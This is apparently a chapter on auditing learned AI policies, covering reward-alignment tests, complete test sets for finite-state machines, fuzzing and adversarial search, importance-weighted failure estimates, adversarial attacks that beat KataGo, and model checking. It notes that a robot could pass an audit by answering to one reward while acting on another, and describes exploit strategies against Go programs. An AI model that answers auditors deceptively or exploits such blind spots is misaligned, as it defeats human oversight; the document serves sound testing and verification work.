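The proof depends on both assumptions. A robot might get 1 for each room it cleans, plus a bonus of 5 if it cleans only the attic. It would value the whole house at 3 and any two rooms at 2, so it would answer all three questions correctly. But it would then clean only the attic, for a reward of 6. Its reward function isn't a weighted sum of the rooms, so the three answers don't determine what it does. A robot could also pass if it answered questions according to one reward function and acted on another.

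### What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

Brown and colleagues measured how often misaligned robots pass weaker tests. They generated random grid worlds and, for each, 50 random reward functions, and trained a robot to act optimally on each one. Tests that used the robot's weights or its preferences between trajectories made no mistakes. The researchers then tried three tests for an auditor who can ask only which action the robot would take in a given state:

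- **Critical states.** The auditor asks about every state where the best action is much better than the average one. This took far more questions than the other methods, many of them redundant. Raising the threshold for "much better" shortened the test but let many more misaligned robots pass.
- **States taken from the inequalities.** The auditor asks about one state for each inequality that isn't redundant. This took few questions and was usually right, but it passed some misaligned robots.
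- **Informative trajectories.** The auditor asks about each state along a few trajectories chosen to reveal as much as possible about the reward. This was nearly always right and took more questions than the second method.

These results probably overstate how well the action tests work. All the robots in the experiment were optimal for some weighted sum of the known features, so they satisfied the assumptions behind the proof, and only the auditor's access was limited. A short test would be less reliable for a robot that behaved well in the tested states and erratically elsewhere.

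The human may also be unable to state a reward function. In a driving simulator, the researchers built tests from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. With real preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the best accuracy was 72%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because they had tried to balance the set between aligned and misaligned cases. They labelled each case by judging whether one trajectory seemed reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified". The 72% figure is therefore unreliable, and even taken at face value it is far from proof of agreement.

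Brown and colleagues also prove a result that looks much stronger. An auditor who can design the test environments needs only two of them to check a rational robot across all environments with the same states and rewards. In both, the robot can stay put or accept a gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose the human's rewards run from 0 to 1, a certain state is worth 0.6, γ is 0.9 and the tolerance ε is 1. The permitted error in the reward is ε(1 − γ)/2, or 0.05. The robot should therefore refuse the gamble in the first environment, where it leads to the best state with probability 0.55, and accept it in the second, where the probability is 0.65. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65 on the same scale.

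If the robot passes for every state, its policy falls short by at most 1 in any environment with those states and a discount factor no higher than 0.9. But each of the two "queries" returns the robot's choice in every state at once. With a million states, the auditor has to learn about two million choices, and the robot has to be rational in all of them.

### Machines with a known number of states

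Engineers who test communication protocols and control software use a different kind of structural knowledge. They often describe the required behaviour as a *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed list of internal states and, for each state and input, a definite output and next state. The tester can't see which state the real machine is in. A test set is *complete* if every faulty machine of a stated kind fails at least one test in the set.

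A lamp with one button should turn on at the first press, off at the second, and so on forever. Without knowing the circuit, a tester can't prove with any finite number of presses that the lamp will keep working, because the circuit might count to a million and then jam. But if the tester knows that the circuit has at most ten internal states, 11 presses are enough.

1. The circuit is in some state before each of the 11 presses. There are only ten states, so it must be in the same state before two of those presses.
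2. The same state always produces the same output, so the lamp did the same thing on both presses. If both were correct, the number of presses between them is even.
3. From then on the circuit repeats the sequence of outputs between those two presses. The sequence is correct and has an even length, so the lamp alternates correctly forever.

The test proves agreement only because the number of states is bounded. A circuit with 11 states that returns to its first state after the eleventh press would pass the same test. On the twelfth press it would switch the lamp on when it should be off.

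Tsun Chow extended this idea to machines with many inputs in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978). The tester resets the machine, brings it to each state in the specification and tries each input there. The tester then checks that the machine has moved to the right state by applying further inputs whose outputs differ from state to state. If the machine might have more states than the specification, the tester must also insert every possible input sequence up to a length equal to the number of extra states. With ten possible inputs and five extra states, this multiplies the number of tests by roughly 100,000.

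A deterministic policy with no memory is the simplest to test. It has only one internal state, so trying every input once is a complete test, if there are few enough inputs. A learned policy with a memory is much harder to test. If a neural network carries a thousand 32-bit numbers from one step to the next, its memory can be in up to 2^32,000 states. That number is finite, so a complete test set exists in principle, but nobody could run it.

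### Bounding the size of inversions

For world models, an auditor can sometimes rule out large inversions without testing any policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define what we can call an *ε-inversion*, a pair of policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π′) > ε and J_reference(π′) − J_reference(π) > ε.

The two policies must differ by more than ε both in the model and in reality, but in opposite directions. When ε is 0, this is an ordinary inversion.

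Whether ε-inversions can occur depends on the model's error and on how far ahead the policies' rewards count. For each state and action, the error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. Let δ be the largest such error over all states and actions. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are no ε-inversions in any policy set as long as the effective horizon is at most

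H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues call H the *safe horizon*. The proof has two steps. Writing h for the effective horizon, the model's error on any one policy is at most

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

This is the loss when the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, but the robot actually has a probability δ at each step of falling into a state that earns no further reward. An ε-inversion requires the errors on the two policies to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. That can't happen if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula.

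Suppose δ is 0.001 and the auditor tolerates inversions of up to 1. Then H is (2 + √4,000)/2, or about 32.6 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.969. A policy can earn at most about 32.6 over that horizon, so the tolerance is about 3% of the maximum.

The guarantee weakens quickly for longer tasks. With the same model and a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and B is about 9, so the guarantee rules out only inversions larger than 9. To bring B back down to 1, the model's error must be about 0.0001, a tenth of what it was. The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct an example in which one of two actions is safe, the other risks a fall, and the model ranks them in the wrong order, with an inversion exactly as large as the bound allows.

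δ is hard to know because it is a maximum over all states and actions, and a sample can't establish a maximum. In the easiest case, the model predicts a single certain outcome for each action. By the rule of three, if about 3,000 trials of one action in one state all give the predicted outcome, the error there is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. A world with 1,000 states and four actions has 4,000 combinations to test this way. For all 4,000 bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, each combination needs about 11,300 trials, or 45 million in total. A robot that works from camera images may never see exactly the same state twice.

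Leaving out even one combination removes the guarantee. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 falls from 32.6 steps to 2. The real damage may be much smaller if policies rarely reach that state, but the formula doesn't include how often they do. An auditor can rely on the formula only if something other than sampling limits the error for every state and action, such as an exhaustive calculation or a proof about how the model was built.

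## Does searching for failures do better than random sampling?

A search often finds a failure much sooner than random sampling if the auditor has some way to tell which tests are likely to fail. One search on a simulated robot needed about 33 runs, while random sampling needed about 110,000. But a poorly guided search can be slower than random sampling, and a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a random sample with no failures.

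### Spreading tests out

*Adaptive random testing* assumes that failures cluster. If a test passes, similar tests will probably pass too, so the next test should be as far as possible from all the earlier ones. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives an example in which each test is a number between 0 and 1. If the auditor has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test. The one after that is 0.5, which is 0.2 from both 0.3 and 0.7. With dozens of settings to vary, finding the farthest point takes too much computation, so programs approximate it.

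Sampling the cleaning robot's policies in opposite pairs is a small case of the same idea.

*Quality-diversity search* spreads tests out according to what the system does in them, since many different starting positions can lead to the same crash. The auditor chooses a few measurements of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. For a simulated spacecraft, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, used the place where it first touches the ground and its vertical speed at that moment. One of their two methods, MAP-Elites, starts with random tests and then repeats four steps:

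1. Pick some tests from the grid and change each one slightly.
2. Run the policy on the changed tests.
3. Match each test to the grid cell for the behaviour it produced.
4. If the cell already holds a test, keep whichever of the two gave the policy the lower reward.

Their other method, Novelty Search, ignores the reward and looks only for behaviour unlike anything it has seen before.

### Mutating promising tests

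*Fuzzing* starts with a collection of tests. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random and runs the system on the result. If the system fails, the fuzzer records the failure. If the system passes but the run looked promising, the fuzzer adds the changed test to the collection. It then picks again. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) describes two signs of promise used by MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for policies. One is that a small change to the test made a large difference to the reward. The other is that the policy passed through unfamiliar states.

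Fuzzing works well when near misses are easy to recognise. Suppose a fuzzer testing the cleaning robot's attic-only proxy has reached the pair "attic only" and "bedroom only". This is nearly an inversion, because the proxy scores the first policy higher and the true values are tied. Each mutation adds or removes one room in one of the two policies, so there are six possible mutations. One of them, adding the kitchen to the second policy, produces the inversion. A random mutation has a 1 in 6 chance of finding it, compared with 1 in 28 for a random pair.

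### Optimising against the system

In *adversarial testing*, the auditor freezes the system and trains a second program that is rewarded whenever the system fails. In a driving simulator the second program might control the weather and the pedestrians, and in a game it might play as the opponent. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm makes the program more likely to repeat the actions that led to failures. (Ariq and Ahmad trained policies inside a frozen world model, which puts similar optimisation pressure on a proxy.) Alternatively, the auditor can train a program to predict which tests the system will fail, and run those first.

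### Many failures, or the first one sooner?

Mazouni and colleagues compared their two quality-diversity methods with MDPFuzz and random testing on three simulated tasks. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows how many failures each method found compared with random testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
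| Landing a spacecraft | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Walking on two legs over obstacles | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Driving a taxi around a grid | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three. Novelty Search's results depended on how the researchers measured behaviour. Across four definitions of the walking robot's behaviour, it found anywhere from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more.

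Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more varied ones. For the spacecraft, MAP-Elites found failures in nearly three times as many grid cells as random testing, but the final states of its failed runs were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape. Having more failures may also account for part of the difference, since more points in the same space tend to lie closer together.

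An auditor who wants to know whether a system ever fails needs only one failure. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how many tests each method took to find the first failure. They used four agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, drive a weak car up a hill and keep a humanoid robot upright. The agents failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and each method was run 20 times on each agent. The table gives the average number of tests.

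| Method | Pole | Spacecraft | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz, another fuzzer | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| G-Model, which learns to generate tests | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

Random testing beat all four older methods on the pole and the spacecraft. Three of those methods use the reward to find near misses, and how well this works depends on the task. Every successful run with the pole earns exactly 500, so the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from other successes. For the spacecraft, many safe landings earn low rewards, which led the searches away from the failures. For the car, tests with low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests.

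That figure of 96 leaves out 2,000 passing tests that the researchers generated at random to prepare the fuzzer. The car fails in about 0.056% of random tests, so an auditor running 2,000 of them would have a 67% chance of finding a failure before the fuzzer started.

Lin and colleagues' own method combines spreading tests out with a person's guess about which ones are hardest. For the pole, the guess was that the agent would struggle most when the cart and pole started at the limits of their allowed positions and speeds. The guess probably accounts for much of the method's advantage. For the car, the failures were slightly to one side of where the researchers expected them, and the method needed more tests than MDPFuzz. On the humanoid, the method's lead over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites was not statistically significant.

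Mazouni and colleagues found that MAP-Elites produced up to three times as many spacecraft failures as random testing, while Lin and colleagues found that it was no faster at finding the first failure. The two studies tested different agents, but both results could easily hold for the same agent. Once MAP-Elites finds a failure, it mutates that test and finds many more nearby. These extra failures help a developer who wants to understand the fault, but they add little for an auditor whose claim was already disproved by the first one.

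They can also give a misleading picture of where the system fails. In 10,000 tests with the pole, MAP-Elites found many failures but missed those in which the cart started at the far left of its range, barely moving. Lin and colleagues think more tests would probably not have revealed them. If the developer fixed every reported failure and repeated the audit, the second audit could be clean even though the agent still failed in that region.

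G-Model did worse. In 19 of its 20 runs on the car, it made 100,000 tests without finding a failure. The rule of three, applied to one of these runs, would put the failure rate below 0.003%, but the real rate was about 19 times that. The generator had not trained properly and tended to produce tests at the edges of the permitted range, while the car's failures were near the middle.

### Tests that work on other policies

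A search aimed at one policy may find weaknesses that no other policy has, which is a drawback for an auditor with a set of policies to test or a developer who retrains every week. Betten and colleagues looked for tests that many policies would fail. In four simplified Atari games, they ran 15 trained policies on each candidate test and scored the test by the share of policies that failed. A test that all 15 failed scored zero, since it might have been impossible to pass. They then tried the selected tests on 20 other policies of similar strength.

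How often one policy's failures carried over to other policies depended on the game. When the researchers selected tests that a single policy had failed, about 88% of the other policies also failed them in Space Invaders, but only about 25% did in Breakout. When the candidate tests came from MDPFuzz, selecting with 15 policies raised the failure rate among the other policies by 5 to 17 percentage points.

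Choosing only the hardest tests produced near-copies of one another. In Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest tests led the policies through only about two distinct game situations per test. When Betten and colleagues instead kept the hardest test in each cell of a behaviour grid, the figure rose to about 31. The grid made no such difference in Breakout, which is simpler and has no randomness.

### Learning from weaker agents

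Failures are hard to predict when a system rarely fails, because there are few examples to learn from. But an agent fails often early in training, and the developer already has records of those failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on these records to estimate the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To audit the finished agent, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

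The comparison covered five agents on each of two tasks. For the median agent in a driving simulator, random sampling took 1,000 runs on average to find a crash, while a search guided by a failure predictor took 5. For the median humanoid robot, which had to stay standing, random sampling took 110,000 runs to find a fall and the search took 33. A random audit of the humanoid with 300,000 runs, slightly more than its training took, would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. Random sampling needed 77 hours on average to find a fall, compared with 6 minutes for the search, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

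The predictor doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. If it overestimates every risk by a factor of ten, it still ranks the starting conditions correctly, and the auditor runs the same tests. But it depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its weaker versions, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would be insufficient if the failures looked nothing alike.

A simpler method replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It took about 10,000 runs to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, far fewer than random sampling needed. For one of the five agents, however, it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions but still failed under others.

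### Correcting for a biased search

In the driving test, the search found a crash about once in every 5 runs, although the car crashed about once in 1,000 ordinary runs. The auditor can't report the first figure as the crash rate, because the search picks dangerous situations on purpose. Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used on language models, includes a correction for this called *importance weighting*. Let p(x) be the probability of test x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the search. Each failure then counts as

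w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

For example, suppose 1% of journeys are on icy roads but the auditor simulates ice half the time. An icy crash then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a dry one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car crashes on 2% of icy journeys and 0.01% of dry ones, its true crash rate is about 0.03%. In 1,000 tests, the auditor can expect ten icy crashes, which contribute 10 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.02% to the estimate. Most audits will include no dry crashes, so their estimates will be about a third too low. About one audit in 20 will include a dry crash, which adds 0.2 percentage points and makes the estimate about seven times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be badly wrong if the search undersamples a kind of failure.

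Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimated failure rate varies least when the search draws each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its failure probability. They used the predictor's estimates of the failure probability. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving runs, compared with 11,000 for random sampling. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000.

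These estimates can also help a developer choose between agents. In a comparison of 50 versions of the humanoid, random sampling found no failures in 36, so it couldn't rank those 36. The weighted search led to a choice that was over three times more reliable.

A clean search has no failures to weight, but the weights still give an upper bound. Let M be the largest weight any test could have. The search then tries every test at least 1/M times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, so the failure rate in the search is at least 1/M of the ordinary rate. A clean run of n tests puts the rate in the search below about 3/n, and therefore puts the ordinary rate below about

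3M / n.

In the icy-road example, M is 1.98. A clean run of 1,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the overall crash rate, twice the bound from a clean random sample of the same size, but the auditor learns much more about ice. The 500 icy tests in that run give an upper bound of 0.6% on the crash rate on ice. A random sample of 1,000 journeys would include only about ten icy ones, which would give a bound of 26% if all ten were clean.

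If the search never tries some cases, M is infinite and the run gives no bound. The bound also requires independent draws from a distribution the auditor knows. Fuzzers, quality-diversity methods and trained opponents use earlier results to choose their next test, and usually nobody can calculate how likely each test was. The simplest remedy is to use random sampling for half of the n tests. If none of those finds a failure, the failure rate is below about 6/n, however the search chooses the other half. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running both methods side by side, because this at most doubles the testing needed when the predictor is poor.

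### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than people do. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said he still couldn't be confident of winning consistently. Games against ordinary opponents, however strong, would therefore have suggested that KataGo had no serious weaknesses.

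In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, because an opponent that loses every game has little to learn from.

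The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass until passing was harmless. The patched version won all 1,000 games against the same opponent.

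Repeating the attack on the patched version produced a new opponent that won all 1,048 of its games. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only a move before the capture. Both opponents lose to human amateurs, so they do not win by playing Go well. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring strategy from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

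KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. The table gives the ring attackers' win rate against each version. The middle column shows how many steps of look-ahead search KataGo used per move. The standard program needs only a few dozen to play at a superhuman level.

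| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, from 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Each defended version held up well against attacks it had trained on, and Tseng and colleagues found that this kind of defence took little computation. *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, the laboratory behind the study, reports that more search also helped. One attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But newly trained attackers beat all three defences, mostly with variations on the ring that people find easy to counter. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo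 gave away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at a lower level of search, and its training took 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack puts a lower bound on how badly an opponent can beat a system. Game theorists define a player's *exploitability* as the amount by which the best possible opponent would outscore the result that perfect play guarantees. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take turns to go first, perfect play guarantees an average of 0.5. Therefore

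exploitability ≥ attacker's win rate − 0.5.

An attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. If the attacker loses every game, the lower bound is −0.5, which is uninformative because exploitability can't be negative.

The patched KataGo's 1,000 wins against one opponent are an example. By the rule of three, they put an upper bound of 0.3% on that opponent's win rate. But they sample only one of the possible opponents, just as a thousand trajectories of one policy sample only one policy. The next opponent won 1,048 games against the patched version, which showed that it was about as exploitable as a player can be.

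The result can depend heavily on which attacker the auditor uses. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of defence. One won 81% of games at a low level of search but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, and more training didn't help. The other won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. An auditor with only the first attacker might have decided that KataGo was safe at 4,096 steps.

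The same experiment produced several false signs of improvement. The fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo looked more robust than the others because they lost relatively few games to the attackers trained against them, but the final attacker beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training, and that those three versions were no more robust than the last.

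An auditor has to tune the attack to the system under test, because training settings that produce a strong attacker against one system may produce a weak one against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with six defended agents and 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against each agent overlapped little with the strongest 5% against the others.

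Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and many groups published defences that had withstood the attacks they tried. Anish Athalye and colleagues in 2018, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, designed new attacks for each published defence they re-examined, and broke most of them. Often the defence had made failures harder for standard attacks to find without removing those failures.

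Better attack methods can also reduce the computation needed to find failures. Wang and colleagues spent about 2,200 days of GPU time on their ring attacker, which few auditors could afford. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses quality-diversity search instead of a trained attacker to find situations where a policy plays badly. Later attackers can also build on earlier ones, as when Tseng and colleagues usually started from Wang and colleagues' attacker.

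An auditor whose attack fails can still make a claim that might be true, as long as the auditor states the method and the amount of computing used. For example, the auditor might report that attackers trained by a certain method, for up to 500 processor-days each, won fewer than 1% of their games. If several independent training runs supported it, that claim would give a buyer some idea of how much computing a similar attack would need. It wouldn't cover someone who has a better method or starts from an attacker that has already beaten a related system.

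## What can model checking prove that sampling cannot?

Model checking can prove that a system never fails, if engineers can describe it as a mathematical model small enough for a computer to explore completely. A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach and returns either a proof that the model meets a requirement or a run that violates the requirement. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, developed the method independently in the early 1980s.

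### Exploring every state

The model is a *transition system*. It consists of a set of states, one or more of which are starting states, and a list for each state of the states that can come next. The simplest requirement is that no unsafe state is reachable from a starting state.

Suppose a cleaning robot works on an upper floor with a staircase. A sensor detects the edge of the stairs, but dust can blind it.

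| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Docked | Starts cleaning with a clear sensor |
| Cleaning, sensor clear | Reaches the stairs (50%), docks (49.99%) or gets dust on the sensor (0.01%) |
| At the stairs, sensor clear | Turns back and goes on cleaning |
| Cleaning, sensor dusty | Reaches the stairs (50%) or docks, which wipes the sensor (50%) |
| At the stairs, sensor dusty | Falls |
| Fallen | Nothing |

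The robot falls on one outing in 10,000, so an auditor who watches 1,000 outings has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a fall. A model checker ignores the percentages and keeps a list of the states it has found:

1. It starts with the docked robot, which can only start cleaning with a clear sensor.
2. From there the robot can reach the stairs with a clear sensor or get dust on the sensor, so both states go on the list.
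3. At the stairs with a clear sensor, the robot can only go back to cleaning. With a dusty sensor, it can go on to the stairs.
4. At the stairs with a dusty sensor, it falls.

The checker reports this path to the fall after examining eight transitions. It would find the path just as quickly if dust reached the sensor once in a billion outings.

Now suppose an engineer reprograms the robot to go straight back to its dock when the sensor is dusty. The checker finds four reachable states, and every transition from them stays within the four. None of them is a fall, so the robot in the model never falls, however long it runs. The list of states is also a certificate of this, since anyone can check that no transition leaves the list, whereas sampling produces certificates only for failures.

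### Checking a learned policy

To check a learned policy, the auditor needs a model of the environment, and the policy supplies the decisions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this method to language models. One of its test environments, Frozen Lake, is a grid of 16 icy squares where an agent must reach a frisbee without falling into one of four holes. The agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.

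Their tool prompts the language model with a written description of the first square, takes the move it returns, and adds every square where that move might lead. It then does the same for each new square. Reaching a hole or the frisbee ends the run, so only 11 squares need a move, and 11 answers determine everything the language model would do in this world. This works only because the prompts left out earlier moves and the researchers fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. The size of the model's neural network doesn't matter, because the tool uses only the answers.

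Model checkers can also compute probabilities. For the original stair robot, let x be the probability of falling before it docks. Half the time the robot reaches the stairs and turns back, which returns it to where it was. It gets dust on its sensor with a probability of 0.0001, and then falls half the time. Therefore

x = 0.5x + 0.0001 × 0.5,

which gives x = 0.0001. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains, simulation estimates such a probability from sampled runs, while the model checker Storm computes it from the whole model, up to a small numerical error.

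A model checker can find the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One treatment saves 30% of patients immediately and moves the other 70% to a second stage, where 80% survive, so the overall survival rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. With the other treatment, 60% die and 40% reach the second stage, so the survival rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. Every policy in this model therefore has a survival rate between 32% and 86%. An auditor who sampled policies would learn only the survival rates of those in the sample.

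### State explosion

Most systems have far too many states to explore. A robot with 100 possible positions, 100 battery levels and 30 rooms that are each clean or dirty has 100 × 100 × 2^30 states, or about 10 trillion. A computer that checked a million states a second would take four months. A second robot, with its own position and battery, multiplies the number of states by 10,000, and the check would take about 3,400 years. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*.

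Language models have the same problem with their inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token prompts.

Gross's tool explores only the states that a particular policy can reach, which sometimes makes the problem manageable. If there are still too many reachable states, the auditor has to approximate.

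### False alarms and missed failures

An *over-approximation* contains everything the system can do, and possibly some things it can't. If it contains no failure, the system has none either, but a failure it does contain may be one the system could never produce. An *under-approximation* contains only things the system can do, but possibly not all of them. Testing is an under-approximation because the observed runs are a subset of the possible ones.

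| Method | If it finds a failure | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the whole model | The failure is real | There is none |
| Over-approximation | The failure may be a false alarm | There is none |
| Under-approximation | The failure is real | There may still be one |

(All of these verdicts are about the model.)

Clarke and colleagues' *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) describes a way to remove false alarms automatically. Suppose, for example, that the checker for the reprogrammed stair robot saves memory by merging states that differ only in whether the sensor is dusty. A merged state can lead to any state that one of its members can lead to. The merged state "at the stairs" can therefore lead to a fall, because a robot with a dusty sensor would fall there. The checker reports a failure: docked, cleaning, at the stairs, fallen.

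The checker then replays this path in the full model. There, the reprogrammed robot reaches the stairs only with a clear sensor and then turns back, so the alarm is false. The replay also shows that merging the two "at the stairs" states caused the false alarm. The checker splits them into one state with a clear sensor and one with a dusty sensor, then tries again. This time it finds only three reachable states (docked, cleaning, and at the stairs with a clear sensor), and none of them leads to a fall. This proves that the modeled robot cannot fall. The proof needed one state fewer than the full exploration because the checker did not need to distinguish a clear sensor from a dusty one during cleaning. The reduction can be much greater in a large system, where one merged state may stand for billions of states in the full model.

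*Counterexample-guided refinement* changes the model but not the system. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), adapted the idea to repair policies. Their program searches for failed runs, retrains the policy near where it failed, and searches again. The search is an under-approximation, so a clean run does not prove that no failures remain. *VESPA* (2026) describes earlier work that is closer to the original method. That work divides the possible states into blocks, verifies a neural policy on them, splits the blocks where the policy is unsafe, and then retrains the policy from scratch.

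Verifiers for neural networks also over-approximate and refine. Suppose a network copies its input, a number between 0 and 1, into two neurons and outputs the difference between them, which is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron computes an output range of −1 to 1, because each neuron lies between 0 and 1. It therefore can't prove that the output stays below 0.6. If it splits the inputs at 0.5 and treats each half separately, the output range is −0.5 to 0.5 in both halves, which is enough for the proof.

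Splitting can take a very long time because the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). The underlying problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Peter O'Hearn's *Incorrectness Logic* (2020) presents a logic for the opposite direction. In the standard logic of programs, which Tony Hoare published in 1969, {P} program {Q} means that if the program starts in a state satisfying P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q, so Q over-approximates the program's results. In O'Hearn's logic, [P] program [Q] means that the program can reach every state satisfying Q from some state satisfying P, so Q under-approximates the results.

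Hoare's logic can prove that a program that doubles a whole number returns a whole number. This is true but allows 3, which the program never returns. O'Hearn's logic can prove that the program can return any multiple of 4, which is true but leaves out 2. If the result controls a machine that breaks only at 8, O'Hearn's statement proves that the machine can break. If the machine breaks only at 3, an engineer relying on Hoare's statement gets a false alarm. If it breaks only at 2, an engineer relying on O'Hearn's statement misses a real failure. O'Hearn's statement still covers infinitely many possible results, whereas a test covers one.

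Jain and colleagues check whether a policy could have avoided a crash by considering only alternative policies that differ from the original in at most r decisions along any run. Because this under-approximates the set of alternatives, they can prove that a crash was avoidable but not that it was unavoidable.

### Statistical model checking

When a model is too large to explore, *statistical model checking* runs it many times and estimates how often it meets the requirement. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the number of independent runs needed. To get an estimate within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − α, it is enough to take

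n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so that many runs is enough whether the model has six states or 10 trillion. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many runs.

The result is still a statement about a rate. The original stair robot would fall about twice in 18,445 outings on average, and there is a 16% chance that it wouldn't fall at all. Either way the auditor could report only that the robot falls on less than about 1% of outings, which is equally true of the reprogrammed robot that never falls. (After a clean run, the rule of three gives a better bound, about 0.016%. Hoeffding's formula is cruder because it has to work for every rate, including those near 50%, where estimates vary most.)

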